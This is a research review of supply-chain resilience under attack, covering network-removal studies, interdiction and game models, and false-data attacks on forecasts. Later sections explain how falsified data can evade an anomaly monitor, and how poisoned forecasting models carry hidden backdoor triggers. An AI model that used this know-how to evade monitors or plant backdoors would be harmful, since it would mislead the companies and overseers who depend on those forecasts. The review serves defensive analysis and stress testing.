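The size of the largest connected part is a crude measure for a supply chain, because fifty shops that can pass stock to one another count as a large part even if no warehouse is left to supply them. Zhao and colleagues (2011), in *Analyzing the resilience of complex supply network topologies*, therefore distinguished nodes that supply goods, relay them and consume them. One of their measures is the share of consuming nodes that can still reach at least one supplier. They also proposed a rule for growing a network, in which new nodes are linked to existing ones based on how well connected and how close those nodes are. In their simulations of a military network, the rule gave balanced resilience against random and targeted loss, which is useful to a designer who does not know which to expect.

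In *Ten-tier and Multi-scale Supply Chain Network Analysis of Medical Equipment*, Lavassani, Boyd and colleagues applied a similar measure to real data. Using mostly companies' financial filings, they traced the suppliers of 267 medical equipment distributors back through ten tiers, which produced a network of 44,927 firms and 115,118 links. They then measured the share of end suppliers (those with no known suppliers of their own) that an average distributor could still reach.

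The paper illustrates why a network's ability to deliver supplies differs from its connectedness. If the tiers are stacked in layers with the distributors at the bottom, a horizontal cut leaves two large connected parts but stops all supply. Several vertical cuts leave many separate parts, but each may still be a working supply chain from top to bottom.

Lavassani and colleagues removed firms at random, by number of employees, and by PageRank, a score that rates a firm highly if other highly rated firms link to it. They also ran PageRank with the links reversed, which favours firms further from the distributors.

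| Order of removal | Firms removed before reachable end suppliers fall to 20% | Firms removed before they fall to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 27% | 58% |
| Most employees first | 11% | 23% |
| Highest reversed PageRank first | 8% | 16% |
| Highest PageRank first | 3% | 10% |

The most effective of these attacks removes about 3% of firms, roughly a ninth as many as random removal requires for the same effect. That is still some 1,350 firms, far more than any saboteur could destroy. The results for countries are more worrying, because removing the single most important country cut the reachable share to about 25%, and a government could do something similar with an export ban.

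The study assumes that firms cannot find new suppliers, which exaggerates the damage, and that the remaining suppliers have unlimited capacity, which understates it. The filings mainly list large suppliers and customers, so the map omits many small firms that might serve as backups. These problems affect both the random and the targeted results, so the gap between them is probably more reliable than either figure.

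### Stock, capacity and substitutes

A node-removal test treats a supplier's failure as immediate and permanent. A plant with four weeks of stock and a six-week recovery would count as lost from the first day, although its customers would go short for only two weeks. Nair and Vidal (2011), in *Supply network topology and robustness against disruptions*, accounted for some of this by combining node removal with the Beer Game. They simulated firms ordering by the game's rules in 20 networks, ten with hubs and ten with random links, and varied how often nodes failed or were attacked and how long they stayed down. Average path length, local clustering and the size of the largest connected part were all significantly associated with the firms' performance, so connectivity provides some information about stock and service.

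However, their firms trade one generic good and never switch suppliers. Orders to a failed firm wait until it recovers. The ordering rule also imitates human managers, as observed in a 1989 experiment, whereas an autonomous purchasing agent might cancel or duplicate the order within minutes.

Even when a supply network looks robust, its customers often have trouble switching suppliers. *The moderating impact of supply network topology* found that rerouting orders after a disruption does not work well in networks with hubs, because customers have few alternative suppliers. Such a network can stay connected after a random loss and still leave some customers without parts.

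*Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network* (Rolf, Inoue and Lang, 2026) models supplier switching in detail for about 77,000 firms in the global car industry. When a supplier fails in the simulation, each customer has as many weeks to replace it as the stock on both sides allows. Every week the customer asks three other firms, which accept only if they have spare capacity. This capacity averages about a quarter of what they already deliver. A customer that finds no replacement in time may fail too, and its own customers then start searching.

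When a supplier in the top 10% by number of links failed, 16 or 17 other firms failed as a result on average, compared with about one or fewer when the failed firm had only one link. This agrees with Albert and colleagues that well-connected firms matter more, but the damage was tiny compared with the collapse of a whole network, and about a third of the failures among the best-connected suppliers caused no others.

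The result depends heavily on what counts as a substitute. Bosch's Korean subsidiary lists 101 products, from brakes to door modules, but the records show it supplying Beijing Hyundai with only engine control units and on-board diagnostics. If any firm that shares a product with Bosch can replace it, a maker of door modules could take over that supply. Under this loose rule, a hub failure brought down fewer than four other firms on average. The average was 16 or 17 when the substitute had to make a product similar to the one lost. That figure is uncertain because only 6% of the links have recorded products and the researchers had to fill in the rest. The method that best matched the records raised the average to 52.

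Ranking suppliers by network position alone identified 20 of the 50 whose failure did the most damage in the simulation. Adding a measure of how hard each supplier's products are to replace raised that number to 32. An attacker who knows which parts have few makers can therefore choose better targets than one who knows only the network's structure.

Zhao, Scheibe and colleagues (2018), in *Supply Chain Network Robustness Against Disruptions*, are more confident about maps. They calculated how many units a damaged distribution network could deliver and at what cost, and found that connectivity measures approximated the results accurately and much faster. The two findings are compatible because the 2018 model does not distinguish between kinds of goods, so one warehouse can replace another as long as a route and enough capacity exist. That assumption may be reasonable for a retailer's warehouses,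 but it is a poor one for engine control units.

### When suppliers fail together

A buyer protects itself against the loss of a supplier mainly by having a second one. Suppose each of two suppliers is out of action in 2% of weeks. If their failures are independent, both are out in

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004

or 0.04% of weeks, which is about once in 48 years. A third supplier of the same kind would make a complete loss a once-in-2,400-years event.

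Now suppose that the suppliers run on the same ordering software, and that something disables it in 0.1% of weeks. This is a common cause, a single event that makes several things fail at once. With q for its probability and p for each supplier's own failure rate, the chance of losing both is

q + (1 − q)p² = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0004 ≈ 0.0014

or about once in 14 years. Adding the third supplier now improves this only to once in 19 years, because the software takes out all three. A faulty update could do this as well as an attacker, but an attacker who wants to stop the buyer's production will look for whatever its suppliers share, and he needs only one intrusion. Once he has access, 0.1% is no longer a meaningful figure.

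Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2021), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, show how a small common shock can do great damage even when every link still fails independently of the others. Each firm in their model needs m different inputs and has n possible suppliers for each. Each supply link works with probability x. If a fraction r of the firms at one stage can produce, the fraction that can produce at the next stage is

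R(r) = (1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ)ᵐ

A given supplier delivers with probability xr, since it must be able to produce and its link must work. All n suppliers of an input fail with probability (1 − xr)ⁿ, so at least one delivers with probability 1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ. The firm needs at least one supplier to deliver for each of its m inputs.

The calculation starts from a stage where every firm can produce (r = 1) and applies the formula again for each further stage. With two inputs and two suppliers for each, it gives:

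| Chance that each link works | Firms able to produce after ten stages | After very many stages |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 97% |
| 85% | 87% | 86% |
| 84% | 83% | 0% |
| 80% | 42% | 0% |
| 75% | under 0.1% | 0% |

In a very long chain, production collapses from 79% to nothing when the reliability of the links drops below about 84.4%. Elliott and colleagues call this a precipice. With ten stages, the depth of the medical-equipment network, production falls steeply but does not collapse all at once. A shock that lowers the reliability of every link from 85% to 80% halves production, although a buyer watching any one supplier would barely notice the change.

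The model is robust to isolated failures partly by construction, since it has infinitely many small firms and no hubs. When each firm decides for itself how much to spend on reliable suppliers, there is a range of conditions in which firms leave the network at the precipice, whereas a planner who cared about total output never would. Elliott and colleagues have in mind shocks such as weaker courts or tighter credit. An attacker who made every delivery slightly less dependable, say by tampering with a booking system that most carriers use, would have the same effect in the model without destroying any suppliers.

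Common causes are not the only reason to worry about joint failures. Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner (2026), in *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk*, used tax records from 2015 to reconstruct the supply network of Ecuador, with 86,385 firms and 3.4 million links. They simulated the failure of pairs of firms and compared the lost output with the sum of what each firm's failure would cost alone:

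amplification = loss when both fail ÷ (loss when the first fails + loss when the second fails)

For most pairs of firms, the loss if both fail together is close to the sum of the losses if each fails alone. In a random sample of two million pairs, the joint loss was more than four times that sum for only 0.14%. For the worst pair, it was 257 times the sum. Those two firms' separate failures would reduce national output by less than 0.4% in total, but their joint failure would reduce it by 94%.

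In that pair, one firm is a small supplier of something essential to a critical customer, and the other is a large firm in the same industry. If the small supplier fails alone, the customer can buy elsewhere. If the large firm fails as well, too little of the industry remains to replace the lost supply, so the customer stops and the failure spreads. The large firm need not trade with either of the others, so the customer could easily be unaware that it depends on the large firm.

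Random testing is very unlikely to find such pairs. None of the two million random pairs severely disrupted the network. To find 28 pairs that each cut output by more than 90%, Fialkowski and colleagues had to fail hundreds of firms at once and then work out which of them mattered. There are about 3.7 billion possible pairs among the firms they considered, so a tester who drew pairs at random would need about 133 million draws on average to hit one of the 28. Amplification also raises the average loss from a pair by only 0.71%. A stress test that reports averages would therefore show, correctly, that joint failures add little to the average loss, but it would not help defend against an attacker who knew one of the 28 pairs.

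These losses are best read as an upper bound. The model has no stocks, prices or imports, and it estimates how replaceable a supplier is from its market share instead of simulating the search for a new one. The full cascade might take months, during which firms would adapt. The model also contains 64 firms, any one of which would cut output by more than 80% if it failed, which suggests that the model is rather pessimistic. An attacker who could reach one of those firms would have no need to attack a pair. Displacement would make pairs attractive once the obvious targets are well protected.

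### Link counts as a model of an attacker

Removing nodes in order of their number of links is a fixed rule, and an attacker who reasons about the network could often do more damage. Choosing targets by market share, for example, would miss the more damaging attack in Ecuador's seafood supply chain. Fialkowski and colleagues found that losing the two largest cargo-handling firms by market share would cut the chain's output by 6.7%, while losing the largest and the fifth-largest would cut it by 35%.

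The results of the medical-equipment study call for similar caution. When Lavassani and colleagues removed whole industries instead of firms, and measured only whether a distributor could reach at least one end supplier, some random draws did more damage than the attacks they called intelligent. The damage from a ranked attack is therefore only a lower bound on what an attacker could do with the same number of removals. Finding the worst case requires optimising over combinations of targets.

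The rule can also make an attacker look too strong, because it treats every node as equally hard to attack. A port or a central warehouse usually has more guards, more staff and better back-ups than a corner shop. If the warehouse that supplies 100 shops were as hard to attack as all the shops together, an attacker would gain nothing by choosing it, since closing every shop also ends all sales. We can learn little from a test that limits the attacker to ten nodes unless it also specifies how hard each node is to attack.

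An attacker also needs to know the network. Ivanov noted that even advanced companies lack full data on their own suppliers. An outsider may know less. The network data is much harder to get in some of these studies than in others. Lavassani and colleagues worked largely from public filings, which anyone planning an attack could also read. The pairs in Ecuador came from confidential tax records that the researchers are not legally allowed to share.

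## Calculating the most damaging attack

Researchers use an interdiction model to find the worst combination of targets. (Interdiction is the military word for cutting an enemy's supply lines.) In the model, an attacker calculates what every possible combination of losses would cost the company after it has rerouted its goods as well as it can, instead of removing the best-connected sites first. An attack budget limits what the attacker can do, for example by capping the number of sites he can hit. Snyder, Scaparra and colleagues (2005) point out in *Planning for Disruptions in Supply Chain Networks* that without such a limit, the worst case is always the loss of every site.

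### Operator, attacker and defender

Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, start from a model with no attacker in it. An operator, such as a distribution company, decides how much to ship along each route. Let y stand for these quantities, c for the cost of each unit (with a heavy charge for unmet demand), and Y for the plans that capacity and demand allow. The operator's problem is then

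min (y ∈ Y) c·y

An attacker now disables some sites or links. His plan x has a 1 for everything he hits and a 0 for everything else, and X contains all the plans within his budget. The operator has to manage with Y(x), the shipping plans that are still possible. The attacker wants the cheapest of these to be as expensive as possible:

max (x ∈ X) min (y ∈ Y(x)) c·y

Finally, a defender chooses what to protect before the attack. Her plan w has to fit her own budget W, and it leaves the attacker only the plans X(w) that avoid protected sites:

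min (w ∈ W) max (x ∈ X(w)) min (y ∈ Y(x)) c·y

The formula follows the order of events from left to right: the defender protects, the attacker strikes, and the operator reroutes. The defender and the operator, who both minimise loss, are usually the same company, so researchers call this a defender-attacker-defender model. Its value is the largest loss that an attack within the budget can cause under the best defence.

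The attacker in this model sees the defence, knows the network perfectly and wants to do as much harm as possible. Brown and colleagues call these assumptions "strong but prudent", because an attacker who knows less can do no more damage than the model predicts. But the last minimum in the formula assumes, in the company's favour, that the operator finds the cheapest plan after the attack. A company that reroutes badly will lose more than the formula predicts. For an autonomous supply chain, the result is therefore an upper limit on the loss only if the agents replan about as well as an optimiser would.

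The assumption of perfect knowledge is more plausible for public infrastructure than for a private supplier network. Brown and colleagues had teams of military officers collect data on real systems from public sources alone, and the teams often found everything an attacker would need. One team modelled the Louisiana section of the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve. An attacker could stop all output from the unprotected system by destroying two components, the storage sites. Once the defender had protected a core of components linking those sites to the rest of the network, the attacker had to destroy at least seven other components to cut output below half.

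### Why the top single target may not be in the worst attack

Suppose a company has three sites. Losing site A costs $4 million. Sites B and C back each other up, so losing either one alone costs $1 million, but losing both costs $10 million. An attacker who can hit only one site does the most damage by choosing A. If the attacker can hit two, the most damaging choice is B and C, which leaves out A, because losing A and either of the others would cost only $5 million.

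The best defence changes as well:

| Protected site | Worst loss from one attack | Worst loss from two attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4 million | $10 million |
| A | $1 million | $10 million |
| B | $4 million | $5 million |
| C | $4 million | $5 million |

A company that ranked its sites by the loss each would cause on its own would protect A. That is the right choice against one attack, but it would not reduce the loss from two.

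Armies commonly rank the assets they want to defend. Brown and colleagues see a "serious flaw" in doing this for civilian infrastructure, because a ranked list grows only by adding items to those already on it, but the best set of three may share nothing with the best set of two. A town with one bomb-disposal truck would station it in the centre. With two trucks, it would station both away from the centre, in different places.

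They measured the cost of a similar mistake on a standard test model of a power grid with 69 lines, where the attacker can cut four lines and the defender can protect eight. Without protection, the worst attack costs $915,023 an hour in unmet demand. A cautious planner might protect the four lines in that attack and then make the best choice of four more, which reduces the worst loss to $538,192. The best defence reduces it to $421,028, so the planner's rule leaves a loss almost 28% higher than necessary. The best defence protects only two of the four lines in the original attack. The attacker then ignores the other two, although they are unprotected, because they were worth cutting only as part of that combination.

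Rankings work when the total loss is the sum of the losses from hitting each site separately and all sites are equally hard to hit, but they fail when sites can replace each other. The back-ups that protect a company against accidents therefore also make a ranking misleading. An extreme case is the pairs of firms in Ecuador whose joint failure was much worse than their separate failures.

### Guarding at random

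So far the attacker has always seen the defence. Hiding it can help a great deal. Suppose a company has three depots and would lose $9 million if the first were hit, $6 million if the second were hit, or $5 million if the third were hit. It has one guard, who can fully protect one depot at a time.

If an accident is equally likely at each depot, the guard should stay at the first, which leaves an expected loss of (0 + 6 + 5) ÷ 3 = $3.67 million. An attacker who sees the guard there hits the second depot and causes a loss of $6 million.

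Now suppose that the company picks the guard's depot at random each day and keeps the day's choice secret. If the guard is at depot i with probability pᵢ, an attack there costs Lᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on average. The company should make this figure the same for all three depots, so that the attacker gains nothing by choosing between them. Calling the common figure v, and using the fact that the probabilities add up to 1:

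v = 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/6 + 1/5) = 4.19

The guard is then at the first depot with probability 0.535, the second with probability 0.302 and the third with probability 0.163. The attacker may know these probabilities and still can't cause an expected loss above $4.19 million. He can cause more only if he also finds out where the guard is today:

| Guard | Accident | Attacker knows the routine | Attacker sees today's position |
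|---|---|---|---|
| Always at the first depot | $3.67 million | $6 million | $6 million |
| At random | $4.19 million | $4.19 million | $7.40 million |

Compared with a fixed guard, random guarding adds a little to accident losses but saves much more against an attacker who knows only the routine. It does worse than a fixed guard against an attacker who can see where the guard is that day, because the $9 million depot is unguarded on nearly half of all days. A company whose scheduling agent draws the guard's position at random should therefore protect the day's schedule more carefully than the probabilities.

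The attacker's best plan is also random. He hits the third depot 42% of the time, the second 35% and the first, which is the most valuable, only 23%, because the guard is usually there. A stress test that always sends the attacker to the most valuable depot would miss the attacks on the other two.

Brown and colleagues found a large benefit from secrecy in a model of the US border near Yuma, Arizona. With checkpoints, patrols and sensors that an infiltrator could see, the chance of detecting him never exceeded 0.11. One hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks raised it to 0.6. The researchers put little trust in the absolute figures, and add that infiltrators would eventually discover the hidden defences if they were never moved. The company with three depots avoids that problem because its guard keeps moving.

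### Solving the models

A person can list every possibility for three depots. Even the small grid in the power-grid test has up to 860,000 ways to cut four lines and 8.4 billion ways to protect eight.

If the operator's minimisation problem is linear (for example, if costs rise in proportion to the quantities shipped), mathematicians can replace it with its dual, a maximisation problem with the same optimal value. Without the defender's level, the attacker's and operator's problems then become a single maximisation, which standard software can often solve.

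Adding the defender usually rules this out, so the software alternates between the two sides:

1. It proposes a defence and computes the worst attack on it.
2. It adds that attack to a list and finds the best defence against everything on the list.
3. It computes the worst attack on the new defence, and repeats.

The loss against the listed attacks is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss under the best defence, and the loss from the worst attack on any proposed defence is an upper bound. When the two bounds are equal, the software has found the best defence, usually long before it has listed every attack.

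Besides the number of combinations, another difficulty is that nobody knows a quick general way to check a proposed defence, because that means ruling out every attack on it. For many other hard problems, such as finding a delivery round shorter than 100 km, anyone can quickly check a proposed answer. *On the Completeness of Several Fortification-Interdiction Games in the Polynomial Hierarchy* (Boggio Tomasaz, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) proves that several well-known versions, including the protection of shortest routes, of maximum flows and of an electricity grid, are among the hardest problems at the second level of a ladder of complexity classes. Others belong at the third. The authors conclude that nobody can rewrite such problems compactly as a single optimisation, so some kind of alternation is unavoidable.

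These proofs concern the hardest possible networks, and real ones may be much easier to analyze. Snyder and colleagues reported in 2005 that researchers could already find, in a reasonable time, the best protection for networks with hundreds of sites and links.

For larger networks, researchers often settle for a damaging attack that may not be the worst one. Ghosh and Jaillet (2019), in *An Iterative Security Game for Computing Robust and Adaptive Network Flows*, use two shortcuts and keep the more damaging result. The first builds the attack one link at a time, adding the most damaging link at each step. The second repeatedly splits the network at random into smaller parts, attacks those, and then chooses among the links it found. With sites A, B and C, the first method would pick A and then B or C, giving a worst loss of $5 million instead of $10 million. A company that tests its defence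 against such an attacker learns only that its worst-case loss is at least as large as the loss in the test.

Their attacker can see the actual plan for moving goods, so they look for one plan that holds up against every attack. They don't randomise because, as with the depots, random choice helps only when the attacker can't see the result.

### The contested-logistics game

*Contested Logistics* (Černý, Ling and colleagues, 2024) combines random plans with a fairly detailed model of a supply chain. The operator has trucks, trains and planes with limited capacities, several kinds of goods, and warehouses where one vehicle can leave a load for another. The operator chooses the routes while the attacker chooses which links to cut, and neither sees the other's choice. A vehicle that tries to cross a cut link is destroyed with its load. After seeing the attack, the operator can change the loads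 but not the routes.

The game is solved with a method called double oracle. Each side begins with a few plans, and the software finds the best random mixture of them for each side. It then looks for each side's best new plan against the opponent's mixture, adds it, and solves the enlarged game. It repeats this until neither side can gain more than a small amount from a new plan.

One scenario uses a map of southern Britain from a Second World War video game, with two trains and two trucks. Goods count only in complete sets of boots, rifles and helmets. A plan that ignores the attacker scores 31.7 if nobody attacks and zero against an attacker who can cut two links. The best random plan against that attacker scores 9.26 if there is an attack and 23.3 if there isn't, so planning for an attack reduces deliveries by about a quarter when none occurs.

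A second scenario follows Ukraine's attack in January 2024 on a railway bridge that supplied Russian-occupied Mariupol. The map is realistic, but the supplies and demands are hypothetical. Russia is the operator, with one train, one truck and one plane. Each row of the table is a plan made for a certain number of cut links:

| Cuts planned for | Score with no cuts | One cut | Two cuts | Three cuts |
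|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1.60 | 1.20 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Two | 1.44 | 1.12 | 1.04 | 0.64 |
| Three | 1.32 | 1.10 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

In this scenario, planning for one cut loses nothing even if no attack comes. If the attacker can make only two cuts, planning for three loses 5%, while planning for none loses everything. These percentages may not hold for a large company, since the scenario has only 17 locations and three vehicles, but a tester who is unsure how many cuts the attacker can make should probably guess high.

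Černý and colleagues also tried a simpler way to be unpredictable, choosing at random among several plans that would work well without an attacker and shared as few links as possible. In the British scenario, this method never reached half the value of the game's solution, and in the Ukrainian one it reached about 70% at best. Besides varying the routes, the planner evidently needs to work out which links the attacker most wants to cut.

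### Larger road maps and later work

Three of the same researchers applied the method to real road maps the next year. In Černý, Iyengar and Kroer (2025), in *Contested Route Planning*, a single vehicle crosses a network of up to 56,410 junctions, and a computer finds its random routes within seconds or a few minutes. An attack on an ordinary road stops the vehicle with probability 0.2, and one on a bridge with probability 0.5. With an attack budget of six, the chances of getting through are:

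| Journey | Random routes | Fixed route chosen to limit attacks | Fastest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miramar to Carlsbad, California | 70% | 10% | 3% |
| Twentynine Palms to Carlsbad, California | 29% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Kramatorsk to Niu-York, Ukraine | 71% | 20% | 8% |

A routing agent that always takes the fastest road therefore does about as badly as possible against an attacker who knows this. The second journey has bottlenecks that no route can avoid, so randomizing the route helps less there.

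These results give less support to the advice to overestimate the budget. On the first journey, when the true budget is three, routes planned for a budget of six get through 57% of the time, against 85% for routes planned for three. On the second, routes planned for a budget of two do better than those planned for three even when the true budget is three, getting through 50% of the time against 38%. This is probably because the software minimises travel time plus a penalty for attacks rather than maximising the chance of arrival. To avoid this mismatch, a stress test should optimise the measure it reports.

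Chung, Sardak and colleagues (2025), in *Contested logistics*, studied the highways and railways that the US military would use to reach its ports. They cite the 2024 game but return to random and targeted removal of links, and find that highways withstand targeted disruption better than railways. This agrees with Brown and colleagues, who judged road networks remarkably robust and fuel pipelines highly fragile. The finding does not show how much damage an attacker could do by choosing the worst combination of links.

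*Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) compares ways to distribute military assets among bases. A method that fills the most valuable base first puts half of the assets at Kadena in Japan, where they are all exposed once the threatened zone reaches 500 km. Two methods that weigh several threat scenarios keep every asset outside the zone at every radius tested. Their gain on the paper's worst-case score is much smaller, from 0.469 to 0.486 as a third base comes under threat.

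### Assuming a less capable attacker

A defender-attacker-defender model is a form of robust optimisation in which the uncertain quantity is the attack, so Ivanov's complaint about pessimism applies to it too. Snyder and colleagues report one remedy, which is to minimise the expected cost while capping the worst case. The company with three depots might accept an expected loss of up to $5 million from an attack. It could then post its guard at the first depot on five days in six and at the second on the remaining day, choosing the days at random. The expected loss from an accident would be $3.83 million, close to the minimum of $3.67 million.

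It is also possible to assume a weaker attacker. Mai, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Stackelberg Network Interdiction against a Boundedly Rational Adversary*, model one who sees the defence but makes mistakes. He chooses a path through a network, and his probability of choosing path i is proportional to

exp(Uᵢ / μ)

where Uᵢ is what the path is worth to him and μ measures how error-prone he is. As μ approaches zero, he always chooses the best path. As μ grows, his choices become more even, until they look like random accidents. The model assumes that mistakes follow this pattern and that the defender knows μ, which she would have to estimate from past attacks.

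Distributionally robust optimisation needs no theory of how the attacker thinks. The tester specifies an ambiguity set 𝒫, which contains every probability distribution she considers plausible, and minimises the expected loss under the worst of them:

min (w ∈ W) max (P ∈ 𝒫) E_P[loss]

This is the ordinary expected loss when the set contains one distribution, and the worst-case loss when it contains every possible distribution. Brown and Cox's uncertainty set, which has three possible probabilities for attack A, is a small example.

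With the guard always at the first depot, and Uᵢ equal to the loss in millions, the assumptions compare as follows:

| Assumption about which depot is hit | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Each is equally likely | $3.67 million |
| Each has a probability between 0.2 and 0.5, and the worst case applies | $4.50 million |
| An attacker who often errs (μ = 5) | $4.76 million |
| An attacker who seldom errs (μ = 1) | $5.72 million |
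| An attacker who never errs | $6 million |

Placing the guard at random limits the expected loss to $4.19 million in every row, as long as the attacker can't see the day's position. Randomising is therefore the better choice under four of the five assumptions, and the company can decide without knowing which of the four is true.

The attacker may also be unsure whether his attack will work. Park and Bansal (2024), in *Stackelberg Games with k-Submodular Function under Distributional Risk-Receptiveness and Robustness*, compare a cautious attacker, who plans for the least favourable distribution in his ambiguity set, with a bold one, who plans for the most favourable. In their test, the attacker removes some of the data that a program uses to diagnose breast cancer. The program's accuracy on noisy data ranged from 89% to 95% after the cautious attack and from 82% to 96% after the bold one.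 A defender who expected a cautious attacker would have been unprepared for the worst of these results. The experiment did not involve supply chains, but it shows that a more realistic attacker is not always less dangerous.

A freight company can estimate μ for thieves from its theft records, but for a saboteur who has never attacked, it can only guess μ and the limits of the ambiguity set.

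## False data in forecasts, stock records and sensors

In the interdiction models, an attacker can cut links and close sites, but the operator knows which ones still work. A false-data attack can leave every site open, but it alters the records, forecasts or sensor readings that the agents use to make decisions. The agents may then follow their rules perfectly and still order the wrong amount or lose track of a truck.

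### Noise, gaps and chosen falsehoods

Supply chain data contains many accidental errors. Some are noise, as when a clerk scans one case twice and misses another. Others are gaps, as when a shop's connection fails and a day's sales never arrive. Noise tends to average out because it goes in both directions, and an agent that detects a gap can ask for the missing figure or use a recent average. An attacker's false data shifts the figures in one direction, and the attacker can make it look like ordinary data.

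Suppose a purchasing agent buys a product that sells 100 units a week. Its stock target is three times the average weekly sales over the last four weeks, so it starts at 300. Each week the agent replaces what the shop sold and adjusts for any change in the target:

order = recorded sales + change in target

An attacker now adds 20 units to the sales record each week for four weeks. In the first week, the average rises from 100 to 105 and the target from 300 to 315, so the agent orders 120 + 15 = 135. It orders 135 again in each of the next three weeks. Over the four weeks, the agent buys 540 units while customers buy 400, an excess of 140.

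When the attacker stops, the average falls by five a week and the agent orders 100 − 15 = 85 for four weeks, which removes 60 units of the excess. The other 80 remain because they correspond to the invented sales. The record shows them as sold, although they are still on the shelf, so the agent does not order less to use them up until someone counts the stock. This is the damage at a single shop, before any supplier further up the chain reacts to the larger orders.

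If the errors are just as large but random, up or down by 20 with equal probability, the expected excess is zero. That is only an average, since all four errors go up one time in 16 and then produce the same 140 units. Over a longer period the two cases separate. Random errors in the stock record partly cancel, so their typical size (the standard deviation) grows with the square root of the number of weeks, while the attacker's error grows every week:

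| Weeks | Typical random error in the stock record | Attacker's error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 units | 80 units |
| 16 | 80 units | 320 units |
| 52 | 144 units | 1,040 units |

Random errors in the sales record cost money by causing both surpluses and shortages. But a stress test that adds only random errors will underestimate the damage an attacker could do with errors of the same size.

### Staying below the alarm threshold

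Companies often screen incoming data and raise an alarm when a figure is too far from normal. Suppose real sales vary around 100 a week with a standard deviation of 10, and the alarm goes off at three standard deviations above normal. Honest data would set it off about once in 740 checks. The table gives the chance that one check catches an attacker who has inflated every figure in the period:

| What the company checks | Attacker adds 20 a week | Attacker adds 10 a week |
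|---|---|---|
| One week's sales (alarm above 130) | 16% | 2% |
| Four-week average (alarm above 115) | 84% | 16% |
| Sixteen-week average (alarm above 107.5) | over 99% | 84% |

Averaging over a longer period detects smaller falsifications, but detection takes longer. It also works only if the company knows that normal sales are 100. Most forecasting software estimates normal sales from recent records, which the attacker is changing.

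Naveiro (2021), in *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models*, tested this on a supermarket's order for one weekend. A model forecasts sales from 70 days of records, and the best stock for the weekend is 136 units. The attacker, who can alter the last three weeks of records, wants to bring that down to 116. (Naveiro describes this as a cut of at least 20%, but it is about 15%.)

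The supermarket also runs a monitor that looks for runs of surprising data. Each day it divides the probability that the forecasting model gave to that day's sales by the probability that an alternative model gave them. This ratio, Hₜ, feeds into a running score:

Vₜ = Hₜ × min(1, Vₜ₋₁)

A single day with a ratio of 0.5 means little, but five in a row lower the score to about 0.03. The monitor raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold, so it can catch a small, persistent bias even if no single day looks odd.

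Naveiro compared two attacks that both cut the recommended stock to 116 units. One kept the total change to the data as small as possible but would have set off the monitor. The other lowered sales gradually over three weekends, so that the model adapted to the decline and the monitor's score stayed close to its score on unaltered data. Limiting the size of the change is therefore a poor way to represent an attacker who wants to stay hidden. A stress test should run the company's own monitor on the altered data and record whether it raises an alarm.

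The test should also record the decision based on each forecast, because a false forecast does harm only if it changes that decision. In Naveiro's other example, an advertiser should buy space on a web page only if it expects more than about 105 visits. Without tampering, the forecast is about 80, so an attacker who raises it to 100 doesn't change the decision, but one who raises it above about 105 makes the advertiser waste money on the space.

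This unusually well-informed attacker knows the model, the monitor and the data, as an insider might, and plans all his changes at once. An outsider would probably make mistakes that the monitor could catch. The study shows that a monitor can miss a harmful change, but it covered only one product over one weekend, which is too little to show how often that would happen.

### The power-grid comparison

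Electricity companies also forecast demand, and researchers began studying attacks on their forecasts earlier and in more detail. In *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network on Swiss data to predict demand a day ahead, with an average error of only 1.58%. They then altered the temperatures that the network received from an outside weather service. To do this, they only needed to submit inputs and see what the network predicted, without using any knowledge of its internal settings.

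Changing temperatures by at most 1°F shifted the demand forecast by more than 500 megawatts at some hours, in a country that uses between 6,500 and 9,500. Changes of up to 5°F shifted it by more than 1,200. Chen and colleagues then used the false forecasts to schedule generators in a small simulated grid. The grid never had to cut off customers when the forecasts used unaltered temperatures, but it had to do so on more than 100 of 122 test days when an attacker who knew its layout changed temperatures by up to 5°F.

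The size of this effect probably does not carry over to supply chains. The simulated grid kept a reserve of 3% of forecast demand and had to match supply to demand every hour, whereas a shop with three weeks of stock can absorb a bad forecast for a while. But grid operators soon learn how much electricity people used, while a shop with a falsified sales record may not discover the error until the next stock count.

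Two of the findings do carry over. A forecast can be very accurate on unaltered data and still be easy to distort, so a company cannot use its accuracy record as evidence of security. The attacker also never changed the demand figures. A retailer's forecast may depend on other data, such as weather, holidays and competitors' prices, much of which comes from outside the company.

*Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, lists retail among the areas open to false-data attacks, although most of the experiments it describes concern energy. It describes an early detection method that flagged any figure beyond a fixed threshold, and a later one that set the threshold from the data. It also reports that in 2019 Liang and colleagues designed false data that misled load forecasts even with an anomaly detector in place.

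### Poisoned training data

Chen and colleagues attacked a trained model by changing its inputs. An attacker can also change the data a model learns from, which is called poisoning. Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning*, reviewed both kinds of attack on power grids and found much less work on poisoning, because most researchers assume that training is secure. That assumption looks weak for a purchasing agent that retrains every week on its own sales records, because any false figures it receives one week become training data the next.

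Some poisoned models have a backdoor, meaning they behave normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in their input. *BadTime* (2025) tested backdoors in 42 combinations of forecasting model and dataset, though none of the datasets came from retail. On ordinary inputs, the poisoned models' average error was only 0.7% higher than that of clean ones, so a buyer who checked accuracy before installing one would not notice the backdoor. Two anomaly detectors did little better than guessing at spotting inputs that contained the trigger. When set to flag 5% of clean inputs, they caught at most 8% of the altered ones.

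The harm can also come some time after the trigger. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) describes backdoors that let the attacker choose when the forecast is distorted. On weather data, the error between the distorted forecasts and the attacker's intended pattern was less than a sixth of an earlier method's. A retailer could test such a model in March, find it accurate, and still get a false forecast for December.

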